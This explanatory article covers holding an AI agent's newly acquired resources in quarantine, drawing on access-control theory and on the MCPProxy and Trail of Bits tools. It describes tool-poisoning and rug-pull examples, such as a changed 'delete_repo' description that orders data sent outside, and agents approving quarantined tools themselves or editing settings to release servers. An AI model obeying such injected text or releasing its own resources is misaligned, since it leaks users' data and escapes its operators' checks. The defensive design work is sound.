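# Quarantining the resources AI agents acquire until they have been checked

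## What it means to quarantine an agent's new resources

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps with little human direction. A resource is anything the agent obtains during a job that lets it do more than before, such as a rented computer, a password, an account with a company or a new piece of software. Quarantining a resource means keeping it from having any effect until someone has established what its holder could do with it and has decided to release or reject it. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it. The gate is the component that enforces the quarantine, and it has to sit outside the agent so that the agent cannot release resources to itself.

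Suppose a small shop has an agent build its website. The agent requests a machine from the shop's cloud provider to host the site, and gets one. While reading the shop's old code repository, it finds an access key that a former contractor left in a configuration file. It opens an account with an email service to send order confirmations. Then it adds an MCP server from a public directory to resize product photographs. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software.

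These resources are of four kinds. The machine is computing power, the key is a credential (a password, key or token that proves a right of access), the email account is an account, and the MCP server belongs with services and tools. They also reached the agent by different routes. The provider granted the machine, the agent found the key and the MCP server, and it created the account itself. Any kind can come by any route. For example, a provider can grant a key, and an agent with the right permissions can create one. The route matters mostly for timing. Somebody has to hand over a granted resource, so the gate can naturally check it at that point, but nobody hands over a key in an old file, and the agent acquires it on reading the file. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), the closest thing to a full treatment of the subject, adds other agents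 as a fifth kind. A newly started agent is perhaps best treated as a service, though it can acquire resources of its own.

Although the shop agreed to pay for the cloud machine, there is still reason to hold it, because permission to acquire a resource doesn't establish what that resource can do. Zhu and Wang describe a task that may spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only machine. The payment clears, the amount is within the limit and the receipt matches the order, but the provider's records show that the delivery includes an administrator's credential with effects on external networks. The checks miss this because they cover only the transaction. Price doesn't show how much a resource lets an agent do, either. Four free sign-ups under four names yield four workers where the operator meant to allow one.

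### From acquired to released

No standard fixes the stages that a resource goes through, but the published designs agree well enough to give the following sequence.

| State | What the agent may see and do | Who moves the resource on |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired | Learn that its request succeeded, or that it has come across something | The gate, automatically, into the hold |
| Held | Know that the resource exists and awaits a decision; no use of it, and no reading of text it supplies | A checker outside the agent, by starting the inspection |
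| Checked | The same as while held | The operator, or a rule the operator wrote in advance |
| Released in full | Use everything the resource permits | The gate or the operator, back into the hold |
| Released in part | Use the permitted functions only, often through an intermediary | The operator, to widen the release after a further check; the gate, back into the hold |
| Rejected | Learn of the refusal | The operator, by destroying the resource or ordering a new check |
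| Held again after a change | The same as while held; the earlier release no longer counts | A checker, by starting a new inspection |

Zhu and Wang divide the sequence slightly differently, into propose, reserve, dispatch, quarantine, resolve and activate. In the first three steps, a monitor approves the intended acquisition, sets aside the funds or other inputs, and sends the order. Whatever the provider returns goes into a vault that the agent cannot open. A resolver, a program that reads the provider's authenticated records, then determines what the resource can actually do, and the monitor uses that finding to make a new decision about whether to activate it. Even after activation, the agent receives only an opaque handle, a reference that works only through a broker.

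The agent does not appear in the right-hand column of the table. It can ask for a release and give reasons, but in Zhu and Wang's design no model-generated text counts towards the decision. Putting a resource into quarantine is less risky, since a mistaken hold usually only causes a delay. The gate for MCP servers in Glama's *quarantine_security*, an entry in a directory of agent tools, accordingly lets an agent quarantine a server with a tool call but not release one.

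A check can also be inconclusive. For example, the provider's records may not show whether the shop's machine can reach the internal network. In that case, Zhu and Wang allow either assuming the worst that the evidence permits or leaving the machine in quarantine. The same applies to an order that seems to fail and then succeeds late. When a resource is rejected, a refund returns the money but can leave the machine running or the key valid. In their model, a refunded resource therefore still counts against the agent's limits until authoritative evidence shows that nobody can use it.

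The designs differ most on partial release, as their handling of *skills* shows. Skills are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a proposed runtime for agents, loading a skill does not grant the file, shell or network rights that its tools need; those require separate permission. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) ties the extent of the release to how far someone has verified the skill. While an unverified skill is in use, a person must approve every irreversible call. At the next level of verification, calls on the skill's declared list go through without a prompt, but calls outside it may still require one. The unverified skill is not strictly in quarantine, because the agent is already following its instructions. Holding individual actions instead of the skill itself gives weaker protection when the danger lies in those instructions.

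A resource can change after it is checked, which may make the finding out of date. The email service may move the shop's account to a plan with bulk sending, or an administrator may attach a broader role to the machine. The security firm Trail of Bits presents a program that watches MCP servers for such changes in *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025). If an approved server adds a tool or rewords a tool's description, the program blocks that tool until the user approves it. Zhu and Wang apply this rule to every kind of resource. A changed resource must be resolved and activated again, and its old handle stops working.

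### What "inert" requires

A held resource should be inert, meaning it cannot run, authenticate, spend, communicate or influence the agent. This is much harder to ensure for some kinds of resource than for others.

A quarantined key must not authenticate. If the provider delivers it to the gate, the gate can keep the secret and show the agent a reference. The contractor's key is a much worse case because the agent has already read it. Hiding the file afterwards achieves little, since a model can repeat any text in its context (the text it is currently working from). Zhu and Wang concede that quarantine "is not complete" where a provider can create a raw credential directly in a channel that the agent controls, and a found key seems to pose the same problem. The remaining remedies are for whoever administers the key to disable it at the service that accepts it, or for the operator to close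 every path from the agent to that service. The shop may not be able to disable the key if it belongs to the contractor's other client.

A quarantined machine must not reach the network, and it should not take commands from the agent. It may still have to run for an inspector to examine it, so "unable to run" here means unable to run on the agent's behalf. Cloud machines also often come with an identity, a standing permission to use other services in the customer's account. Zhu and Wang point out that the same authorised request can return a machine with a narrow reading role or one with a far broader identity. Amazon's cloud already separates the permission to launch a machine from the permission to give it a particular role, so an operator there can withhold the role while the machine is in quarantine.

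An account in quarantine must not spend money or post. An email account must not send anything, and arguably the agent should not read its incoming mail either. Many services confirm a new registration by emailing a link, so an agent that can read its inbox can use it to open more accounts. Incoming mail may also contain instructions that strangers have written for the agent to follow.

Quarantine must be strictest for tools, because a tool can influence an agent without ever running. An MCP server supplies a description of each tool, and the model reads the descriptions to decide what to call. A hostile server can put instructions in a description, such as telling the agent to send the contents of the configuration file to a certain address before resizing a photograph. An agent reads those instructions when it sees the tool on a list, so the description must stay out of its context during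 the quarantine. Trail of Bits does this by never passing a blocked tool to the model's application, and MCPProxy's *Security Quarantine* describes a gate that also removes a quarantined server's tools from the index that agents search. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) argues more generally that an operator should control which tools the agent is told about as well as which it can run. Its system lists only the permitted tools for the agent, and separately blocks the others in the software that carries out calls, in case the model infers that an unlisted tool exists and tries to call it.

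### Sandboxes and model evaluations

Quarantine differs from sandboxing, which means running a program inside an enclosure that limits its access to files, devices and the network. A sandbox encloses the agent, while quarantine encloses what the agent has obtained, which is often somewhere else. Suppose the shop's agent runs in a tight sandbox whose only opening leads to the cloud provider, which it needs for its work. The sandbox lets the agent request a machine, but the machine starts up in the provider's data centre, outside the sandbox, with its own network connection and possibly its own role. The agent can now do more than before, without having breached the sandbox. Sandboxing can still help with quarantine, because an inspector can try out a held tool in a sandbox, and a sandbox with few openings leaves fewer ways for resources to arrive unnoticed.

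The word "capability" causes the other confusion. In a quarantine check, it means what a resource lets its holder do, directly or in combination with what the holder already has. Developers and outside evaluators also test the capabilities of models, including whether a model could obtain resources on its own. RepliBench, for instance, is a benchmark that breaks autonomous replication (a model setting up working copies of itself) into obtaining resources, getting at the model's files, deploying them and persisting. Zhu and Wang expressly distinguish their work from a benchmark of this sort. An evaluation would test whether the model could find and use the contractor's key. The quarantine check establishes what the key opens, such as the customer database, which doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

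The check has to consider resources in combination, because two harmless resources can be harmful together. In the shop's case, the key might only read customer records, and the email account might only send messages. Either could be acceptable alone, but an agent with both can send the customer list to anyone. Zhu and Wang show that checking resources one at a time is not enough, using a rule that one holder may have a capability to read sensitive data or a capability to publish externally, but never both. The model's skill matters here because a more capable agent will presumably find combinations that the inspector missed. That is a reason to inspect the whole collection of resources, but the check is still not a test of the model.

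### Where the idea comes from, and what to call it

The practice comes from ordinary computer security. In April 1989 OnDisk released an antivirus program called Quarantine, which kept a database of file signatures, detected changed files, and could delete a suspect file, flag it in a report or move it to a separate area. Offices of the period also kept a dedicated computer for testing incoming disks, known as a sheep dip after the pesticide trough that farmers put new animals through. *What is a sheep-dip?* describes it as normally a stand-alone PC, and says that disks with a clean scan go into use while infected ones go into quarantine. The *Abbreviated bibliography of selected works about computer viruses, worms, and related issues* (1990) defines an "isolated system" in much the same way, as a machine generally cut off from networks and loaded with expendable data.

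Apple later applied the hold to individual downloads with File Quarantine, introduced in Mac OS X Leopard in 2007. The browser or mail program flags a downloaded file, and the system doesn't open a flagged file until it has run its checks. Gatekeeper added a check of the developer's signature in 2012, and Apple says it also asks for the user's approval before downloaded software first opens. Critics soon found two gaps. Some file-sharing programs never attached the flag, and Gatekeeper examined an application only the first time it was opened. Apple now says that macOS by default checks all software for known malicious content at first opening, however it arrived. Agents have similar gaps. The contractor's key reached the agent without passing through anything that could flag it, and a tool's description can change after approval, which is the reason for holding resources again.

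The comparison with quarantining a file is imperfect. A file does nothing until someone opens it, and it sits on a disk that belongs to the person who wants it quarantined. But a key works only because a service accepts it, and a rented machine belongs to its provider, so quarantining either may require the cooperation of a company that has no particular interest in the operator's agent.

The practice has no established name in work on AI agents. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) includes a deployment check that new tools, skills and derived agents are "quarantined before activation", which is close to the usage here. The term "admission" is at least as common. *AgenticOS* (2026) uses it for the tests a new skill must pass before entering the running system, and *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) calls for an "admission and classification mechanism"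 for tools that agents discover while running. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, lists an "admission-time scanner" and a release gate as separate requirements. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) uses "resource vetting", which also covers data sources and other agents.

The terms vary because the works cover different subjects. Most deal with tools and skills, and few discuss quarantining a machine or an account in any detail. Zhu and Wang do cover machines and accounts, along with credentials and services, but they exclude the installation of an ordinary tool unless it creates something external, such as an account or a credential. The shop's photo-resizing server might well fall outside their scheme. Their paper is a recent preprint, and they tested the design on synthetic records and local containers, without a live cloud provider.

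## What theory says about confining and checking resources

An operator who quarantines a resource has to keep it from having effects and find out what effects it could have. Computer scientists studied both problems mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, and mostly for programs and users that shared one large computer. Their results carry over to AI agents fairly directly, because the proofs depend on which rights a program holds, not on how it chooses its actions.

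### Why a program that shares anything may leak

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program needs the data to do its job, but the customer wants to be sure that it passes none of the data to the program's owner. The confinement problem is how to ensure this. A leak is in one respect worse than a wrong answer, because a wrong answer at least leaves the customer with evidence of the failure.

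Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program can send its owner a message, write the data to a file the owner can read, or keep it until the owner next runs the program. It can also encode data in the bill, because the owner gets a copy. File locks provide a subtler route. On a system that won't open a file for writing while another program is reading it, a program with only the right to read can signal a one by opening the file and a zero by leaving it closed. The owner reads the digit by trying to open the same file for writing. A program can also signal by alternating between heavy and light use of the machine, which changes how fast other programs run. Lampson calls a route like this, which nobody built to carry information, a covert channel.

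The simplest remedy is total isolation, which bars the program from calling any other program, including the operating system. Lampson judged this impractical. He proposed instead that a confined program may call programs that are trusted or themselves confined, and that the customer should determine what goes into channels such as the bill and the system load. For example, the customer can fix the price beforehand, as in a purchase order, and the operating system can slow the program to an agreed pace. These controls only work for channels that somebody has thought of, and he doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

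A quarantined resource is easier to confine because it has no work to do yet. The shop from the earlier example can leave its photo-resizing server disconnected from everything, and the only drawback is the delay. Confinement becomes harder when an inspector runs the server to see what it does, or when the operator releases it, because the server must then share something. The rule about calls also applies here, so if the server relies on another server that nobody has checked, that one must be quarantined too.

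### The safety question

Confinement concerns information, but an operator also has to worry about rights. If the shop releases a key to its agent, the agent might use it to obtain further rights, and those might lead to more. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) makes this problem precise with an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (an active party, such as a running program) and a column for each object (such as a file, though subjects count as objects too). Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another user the right to read it.

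The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could give a subject a particular right that it lacks. Anyone asking this should first leave out the subjects they trust, because an owner can always give rights away, and the answer would usually be a trivial yes.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. They showed that a table of rights can represent a Turing machine, an idealised computer that works along an unlimited tape of symbols. Each cell of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject has over itself. The machine's current state is also a right, held by the subject at the machine's current position. Each possible move is a command that replaces the old symbol and state with the new ones. When the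 machine needs more tape, the command also creates another subject. The right that stands for the machine's final state then appears in the table if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that answered the safety question for every system could therefore determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

The question becomes decidable if every command performs only a single operation. Commands can test for the presence of a right but not for its absence, so deleting rights, subjects or objects never helps to cause a leak. A new subject or object starts with no rights, so an existing subject can nearly always take its place. With *g* kinds of right, *s* subjects and *o* objects at the start, the shortest sequence that sets up a leak therefore has at most *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 commands. For four kinds of right, three subjects and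 ten objects, the limit is 177 commands, and an algorithm can search the possible sequences up to that length. The restriction is unrealistic, as the authors admit, because even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations.

Banning the creation of new subjects and objects also makes the question decidable, but the worst-case time needed to answer it probably grows exponentially with the size of the table. The question is also decidable in principle for real computers, because their memory is finite, but that doesn't make it easy to answer. These results don't rule out proving that a particular system is safe.

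### Fixing the ways in which rights spread

Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, obtained a much faster answer for a system whose rules are fixed in advance. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four such rules. A subject with a *take* right over something can copy any right that thing holds. A subject with a *grant* right over something can give it any right the subject holds. A subject can also create new subjects and objects, giving itself any rights over them, and can remove rights it holds.

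Under these rules, the time needed to find out whether a subject can obtain a right grows only in proportion to the size of the system. If everything in the system is a subject, the test is whether a chain of take or grant rights connects the recipient to a subject that holds the right. The direction of the links doesn't matter. Suppose an agent can grant rights to a helper program but can't take them from it. The agent creates a folder over which it has both take and grant rights, and gives the helper the right to grant to the folder. The helper then grants its own right to the folder, and the agent takes it from there.

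So rights spread very freely in a take-grant system, at least among parties that cooperate. It is easy to work out whether a right can reach a given party, because a few fixed rules govern the spread and only the connections need checking. The lesson for an operator is to settle on a few ways for agents to pass on rights, rather than let each new tool add its own. The restrictions can be looser than take-grant's four rules. Sandhu (1991) showed that the efficiently decidable cases of a richer model include take-grant and several other well-known schemes.

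Assuming that everybody cooperates may be too pessimistic when the other parties are honest. Snyder therefore also defines theft, in which a subject obtains a right that none of the original holders grants to anyone. The thief must be able to get a take right over a holder. An honest holder can still help by accident if it grants the thief some other right that turns out to be enough for the theft.

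### Why no check can predict every program

The safety question concerns what a holder of rights could do, but an inspector may instead want to know what a particular tool will do, such as whether it ever uploads the photographs it resizes. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The same reasoning applies to actions such as uploading. Given any program that uploads nothing, one can write a tool that runs the program and then, if it finishes, uploads the photographs. A perfect detector of uploads would therefore reveal whether the program ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

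Cohen (1987) gave a similar argument in *Computer Viruses*, where he defined a virus as a program that modifies other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Suppose a procedure always correctly decides whether a program is a virus. Somebody can then write a program that runs the procedure on itself and infects other programs only if the verdict is "not a virus". If the verdict is "virus", the program infects nothing, so the procedure is wrong either way. Cohen argued that watching programs' behaviour doesn't detect viruses perfectly either, because viruses use services that other programs use legitimately. By his definition, even a compiler (a program that translates source code) is a virus when it compiles a new version of itself.

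These proofs rule out a check that is right about every program, but they allow a cautious check that never passes an unsafe program and sometimes rejects a safe one. Harrison and colleagues compare this to testing the grammars of programming languages for ambiguity. No algorithm can decide whether every grammar is ambiguous, but there is a test that never passes an ambiguous one. A grammar that fails may still be unambiguous, and most programming languages pass. An inspector with a tool's complete code could likewise release the tool only if the code has no means of reaching the network and no way of loading further code. No released tool could then upload anything over the network, but the inspector would reject many harmless tools.

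Cohen argued that cautious policies tend to make a system less and less usable for sharing, with complete isolation as the extreme. Giving up the guarantee lets more resources through. A detector can recognize any particular virus, for instance by a distinctive first line, but the virus's author can evade that detector by changing the line. Only measurement can show how often practical scanners err. Evans (2017) concludes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that defenders have to redefine the problem and aim for what works well in practice.

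Rice's theorem doesn't limit the quarantine itself, because a gate can block a tool's network connection without predicting what the tool would send. Where a resource can be restricted, restricting it is usually more reliable than predicting its behavior. With agents, prediction may not even be possible, since many tools run on somebody else's server, where the inspector can't read the code. Attestation provides signed evidence of what software a machine has loaded, but it doesn't show what that software will do.

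### Permission, authority and the revocable forwarder

Research on object capabilities offers a way to restrict a resource without altering it. An object capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies something and grants the right to use it, rather like a car key. (The word has a different meaning in "capability check".) The blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) introduces the idea with the example of saving a document in Microsoft Word. The operating system checks whether the user may write to the file. Word normally runs with all of the user's permissions, so it could also overwrite the user's other files. Under an object-capability design, Word would receive a reference to the one document and could write to nothing else.

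A party's permission is what it may do directly with the references it holds, while its authority is everything it can bring about, including through others. For example, an agent may lack permission to read a customer database but have the authority to learn everything in it, because it can send requests to a program that answers any question about the database. Attenuation means passing on less authority than one has. Someone who can read and write a file can set up an intermediary that carries out only read requests, and hand out a reference to the intermediary.

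An intermediary also makes it possible to take access back. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), objected that earlier analyses had looked only at who holds a reference to what, and had therefore "proved" that capability systems cannot revoke access or confine a program. The revocable forwarder, which programmers also call a caretaker, gets round the supposed proof about revocation. With the shop's email account as the resource, it works like this:

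1. The gate obtains the only direct reference to the account.
2. The gate creates a forwarder, which passes requests to the account while a switch is on and refuses them while it is off.
3. The gate gives the agent a reference to the forwarder, and keeps the switch and the direct reference.
4. The agent sends an order confirmation through the forwarder, which passes it to the account and returns the reply.
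5. The gate turns the switch off, and the agent's next request fails.

The last step removes the agent's authority over the account but leaves its permission unchanged, since the agent can still call the forwarder.

A forwarder that starts with the switch off is a quarantine. The agent can know that it has an account and can refer to it, but nothing it sends gets through. Meanwhile, an inspector examines the account through the direct reference. The gate turns the switch on to release the account, and off again if the account changes. For a partial release, the forwarder passes on only some messages, perhaps single order confirmations but not bulk mail. Zhu and Wang's opaque handle does essentially the same job. In the mailing-list discussion *Comparing capability systems*, Karp and Miller (2026) treat such forwarders, called caretakers, as an option for any capability system.

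The forwarder has to be the agent's only route to the resource, so it doesn't help with the contractor's key, which the agent has already read. If the account returns an email containing a password-reset link, the agent may be able to use the link directly, so the forwarder has to withhold the link or put another forwarder in front of whatever it opens. Turning the switch off doesn't recover information that has already passed through.

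*Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, similarly rejects the claims that capability systems can't enforce confinement and can't revoke access. In a mailing-list thread of the same title, Meijer (2015) quotes the computer scientist Peter Gutmann's complaint that such arguments rest on carefully picked examples and on theoretical solutions that may not work in practice. The complaint is partly valid for agents, because most of the services they use accept ordinary passwords and keys, so somebody has to build and maintain a forwarder for each service.

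### Two modest resources that leak together

Suppose the shop's agent holds a key that can only read the private customer files, and the gate is now checking an account that can post to a public page. The access matrix after release would be:

| | Private files | Public page |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Read | Write |
| Member of the public | None | Read |

Nobody in this table has a take or grant right, so under the take-grant rules the public can never gain the right to read the private files. But the public can still read their contents if the agent copies them to the page.

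*The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) extended the take-grant model to cover such cases. It distinguishes acquiring information *de jure*, by using a right to it, from acquiring it *de facto*, usually with the help of others. The method adds an imaginary read right wherever information could flow, which takes two steps here. The agent can write to the page and the public can read it, so the public can in effect read from the agent. The agent can also read the private files, so the public can in effect read those too. Removing either the key or the account removes the route. Testing for such routes again takes time proportional to the size of the system, so it is quick once somebody has listed the rights.

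A check on the account therefore has to cover both what the agent already holds and what it has read. Withdrawing the key before releasing the account doesn't help if the customers' details are still in the agent's context or saved notes. Lampson required that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next, but an agent can hardly do a long job without such memory.

### Proofs and real systems

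A proof that the public can't reach the private files applies to the real shop only if the model includes every relevant party and right and the software enforces the rules as written. The models also leave out some ways of moving information. Cohen explicitly ignores covert channels, and Bishop and Snyder describe their information flow rules as only a representative sample. The thesis *PRACTICAL TAKE-GRANT SYSTEMS* concludes that a suitably extended take-grant model can be used to examine existing systems for security flaws, which is a more modest aim than certifying that a system has none.

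A system can behave exactly as its model requires and still suffer harm that the model doesn't address. In July 1984 Cohen began testing a virus on a Univac computer based on the Bell-LaPadula model, which is designed to stop secret information from reaching people with a lower clearance. The virus spread from one user to another and from a lower security level to a higher one. The model permits information to flow upwards, so the virus did this without exploiting a flaw in the system. Similarly, proving that the shop's agent can't leak the customer files doesn't stop the agent from deleting them if it has the right to.

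## How tools and software packages are held before use

Quarantine is most developed for MCP servers, partly because the protocol itself provides none. MCPProxy's *The MCP Breach Timeline* (2026) describes how an agent starts planning with a server's tool descriptions as soon as it receives them, with no standard step for verifying them first. MCPProxy, an open-source desktop program that connects agents to many MCP servers, adds that step. It is the closest working example of quarantine for an agent's resources, although it covers only tools.

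### How MCPProxy quarantines a new server

Suppose the shop's agent uses MCPProxy and needs a tool to resize photographs. According to Glama's *Server Configuration*, MCPProxy lets an agent search public registries of servers and add a server from one of them. The agent can therefore find and add a resizing server without help, but the new server starts in quarantine. Its tools stay out of the index that the agent searches, and if the agent calls one anyway, MCPProxy returns a security analysis instead of running the tool.

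The documentation includes a sample analysis of a server with fifteen tools. It flags an external web address in one tool's description and overly broad permissions on another tool, rates the risk as medium and recommends reviewing the descriptions. MCPProxy bases such findings on fairly simple patterns, such as the word "password", commands that run programs, or encoded text that might hide instructions. A legitimate password manager would presumably match the first pattern, so the analysis is more useful for showing a reviewer where to look than for deciding whether a server is safe. The documentation also recommends considering where the server comes from, what its code does and whether it needs network access.

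MCPProxy can also run outside scanners on a quarantined server, according to its *Security Scanner Plugin System*. If the server comes from a public package registry, MCPProxy downloads the package so that the scanners can examine its code. It must do this without running the package, and even requesting a Python package's metadata can execute its build script. MCPProxy therefore accepts only plain registry names, disables install scripts for JavaScript packages and takes Python packages only in prebuilt form. When it can't obtain the code, as with a server on somebody else's computer, the scanners get only the tool definitions, so a clean result shows nothing about what the server does when an agent calls it.

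A critical finding blocks MCPProxy's scanner-linked approval command unless the user forces the approval. MCPProxy converts a scanner's ordinary "error" rating to "high", which doesn't block approval, so a scanner has to explicitly mark a finding as critical to block it. Automatic scanning of quarantined servers was off by default in documentation from June 2026. According to the August notes for version 0.61.0, MCPProxy automatically runs a first scan whenever a server is admitted.

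It is less clear whether a quarantined server runs. The quarantine documentation describes the server connecting to report its tools once someone approves it, and the scanner documentation is based on the assumption that a newly quarantined server has never run locally. But *The MCP Breach Timeline* describes a reviewer reading the tool definitions during the quarantine, and the usual way to get those is to query the server. If the server is on the user's own machine, this means starting an unapproved program. That program could read the user's files even if its tool descriptions were kept from the agent. MCPProxy recommends running untrusted servers in a Docker container (an isolated environment for a program) with no network connection.

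### When a tool changes after approval

Tool poisoning means putting harmful instructions in a tool's description. A server's owner can get past a single review by publishing a harmless description, waiting for approval and then changing the text. Security researchers call this a rug pull. MCPProxy addresses it with a second quarantine that applies to each tool separately.

MCPProxy calculates a SHA-256 hash of each tool's name, description and input schema (the formal list of what the tool accepts), according to its *Tool-Level Quarantine*. The hash is a 256-bit fingerprint that changes if even one character of the data changes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. According to the release notes for MCPProxy version 0.33.4, the hash also covers the output schema, which describes what the tool returns.

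MCPProxy stores the hash when a tool is approved and compares it with a fresh one whenever the server reports its tools. A tool is *approved* if the hashes match, *changed* if they differ and *pending* if it is new and nobody has approved it. Agents can find and call only approved tools.

The documentation illustrates this with `delete_repo`, a tool for deleting code repositories. The approved description reads "Delete a repository (requires admin access)". The server later replaces it with a description that tells the agent to send the repository's entire contents to an outside address before deleting it. The input schema also gains a field for a web address. MCPProxy handles the change as follows:

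1. It learns of the change from the server's own notification, usually within seconds, or from a check that it makes every five minutes.
2. It calculates a new hash, which doesn't match the approved one, and marks the tool as changed.
3. It removes the tool from the search index and answers any call to it with an error.
4. It shows the old and new descriptions and schemas to the reviewer.
5. The reviewer approves the new version or blocks the tool, which hides it from agents.

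The five-minute interval comes from MCPProxy's *MCP Protocol*. A hostile server has no reason to announce a rug pull, so the slower check probably matters more than the notification. Until that check runs, the agent would presumably still find the old description in the index, but its calls would go to the altered server.

A mismatch shows only that something changed, so correcting a spelling mistake blocks a tool just as an attack does. The reviewer has to tell the two apart, which is easy with `delete_repo`, but a real attacker is unlikely to use such obvious wording.

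### What the hash misses

The hash covers the tool's name, description and schemas, but not the server's code or the results it returns. The owner of the resizing server could therefore start keeping a copy of every photograph without changing the hash. A server can also put harmful instructions in its results. An unchanged hash is evidence that the agent is reading approved text, but not that the tool does what the text describes.

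MCPProxy can partly compensate by recording the fingerprint of the container image (the packaged software from which a container starts) and checking it later. By default, it doesn't repeat this check when a server restarts. The check may also miss changes, because some containers start from a general-purpose image and then download the server as a package. The documentation's example does this without specifying a package version, so a new release could change the code while the image's fingerprint and the tool hashes stay the same. Specifying an exact version would prevent this for a server that runs locally, but not for one that runs remotely on its owner's computer.

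Releasing a server approves all its pending tools at once, so if the shop releases the resizing server for one function, the agent gets the server's other functions too. Tools marked as changed stay blocked. One copy of the tool-level documentation also describes a "trust baseline", under which a server that a person adds outside quarantine has its first set of tools approved automatically. Another version of the page, which MCPProxy published in June 2026, doesn't mention this rule and describes every new tool as pending.

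Users can switch quarantine off with one setting. New servers are then available immediately by default, and MCPProxy skips the approval of individual tools. The notes for MCPProxy version 0.24.0 had listed this setting's approval of new servers without review as a critical bug. Users can also exempt a single server, but the effect has varied. In an earlier version of the documentation, MCPProxy still flagged changed tools on an exempt server. The version that describes the trust baseline includes a setting that approves every later change, including malicious ones, but is inconsistent about whether the setting works yet. Operators who rely on any of these behaviors should test the installed version.

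### Which approvals the agent can make itself

A quarantine is only as strong as its rules on release. MCPProxy prevents an agent from releasing a server through the functions it provides, but it doesn't apply the same rule to tools. The entry at Glama for its `quarantine_security` function lists operations for approving one tool or all the tools on a server. The agent's default options are:

| Action | Can the agent do it through MCPProxy's own functions? |
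|---|---|
| Add a server | Yes, and the server starts in quarantine |
| Put a server into quarantine | Yes |
| Release a server from quarantine | No; a person does this in the settings file or another interface |
| Approve a new or changed tool | Yes |
| Approve all new and changed tools on a server | Yes |
| Block a tool | Yes |

If `delete_repo` changes as in the documented example, an agent can therefore approve the poisoned version itself, perhaps only because it needs the tool to finish its job. The agent can also inspect quarantined tools through the same function. If the inspection returns their full descriptions, which seems to be its purpose, the agent reads the hostile text that the search index hid from it.

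*feat(auth): scoped agent tokens for autonomous AI agents* (Dumbris, 2026), a code change by one of MCPProxy's developers, introduced a stricter arrangement in which individual agents get their own access tokens. Each token limits the agent to certain servers and certain types of action (read, write or destructive), and it expires within a year. An agent with such a token can't use `quarantine_security` at all. But MCPProxy doesn't require tokens by default, and it treats a caller without one as an administrator. An operator who gives an agent a token therefore also has to turn on the requirement, so that the agent can't connect without it.

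MCPProxy's token requirement may not stop an agent that can run commands on the same computer. Connections through MCPProxy's local socket, a channel between programs on one machine, don't need a token because MCPProxy relies on the operating system to identify the user. The approval commands use this socket, so an agent running under the user's own login could presumably run them, or edit the settings file to release a server from quarantine. The operator can prevent this by running the agent under a separate login or on another machine, with no access to MCPProxy's files and socket.

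These approval routes are still part of the intended design. In June 2026, Dumbris added commands for approving single tools in *feat(cli): add 'tools approve|reject' for pending tool quarantine* and described them as an alternative to the web page and to MCP. He reported that when he tried them on a running copy, a pending tool became approved as intended. Such tests show that the program changes a tool's state correctly, but they don't measure how often reviewers recognise a poisoned description, and MCPProxy's documentation contains no figures on this.

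### A stricter release in mcp-context-protector

Trail of Bits's mcp-context-protector works on the same principle but gives the agent less control. It runs as a wrapper around a single server and passes messages between that server and the model's application. When a user first installs a server, the wrapper blocks all its tools and withholds their descriptions. The user must review the server's configuration in a separate command-line program, and the wrapper then stores the approved version. Trail of Bits calls this trust on first use. After that, the wrapper blocks individual tools that are new or have changed, but it blocks the whole server if the server's general instructions to the model have changed. MCPProxy's tool hash doesn't include those instructions.

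The wrapper can also quarantine what a tool returns. If the user connects a guardrail, which is software that looks for hostile instructions in text, the wrapper withholds any response the guardrail flags and sends the agent an error message instead. If the user reviews the response and marks it as safe, the agent can collect it by calling a release function. Despite its name, the function only retrieves responses the user has already approved. MCPProxy could give agents a similar function for collecting approved tools, instead of letting them approve tools themselves.

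This covers some of what a description hash misses, because a server whose code has changed may return something the guardrail recognises. It wouldn't help against a server that secretly copies photographs and returns them correctly resized. The wrapper also doesn't have access to the whole conversation, so it can't check whether a call fits what the user asked for. Like MCPProxy, it depends on people reading changes carefully. Trail of Bits recommends central review by security engineers where servers change often.

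Trail of Bits considered two alternatives. The first, a scanner that examines a server only at installation, misses anything that arrives in an update. The second, the Extended Tool Definition Interface, is a proposed revision of MCP that would have developers sign their tool definitions so that applications could verify where they came from. It could be a more durable solution, but every server and application developer would have to adopt it, and a dishonest developer could still sign a poisoned description.

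### How package indexes quarantine suspect projects

Agents that write software also install packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. The Python Package Index, the main public source of Python packages, has had a quarantine since August 2024. Unlike MCPProxy, it makes a new project available as soon as the owner uploads it. The index's administrators quarantine a project only if they suspect it is harmful, usually after somebody reports it.

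Quarantine removes a project from the list that installation programs use, so they can no longer find it. The owner can't change the project while it is quarantined. An administrator examines it and either restores or removes it. Administrators can act before they are certain because a quarantine is much easier to undo than a deletion.

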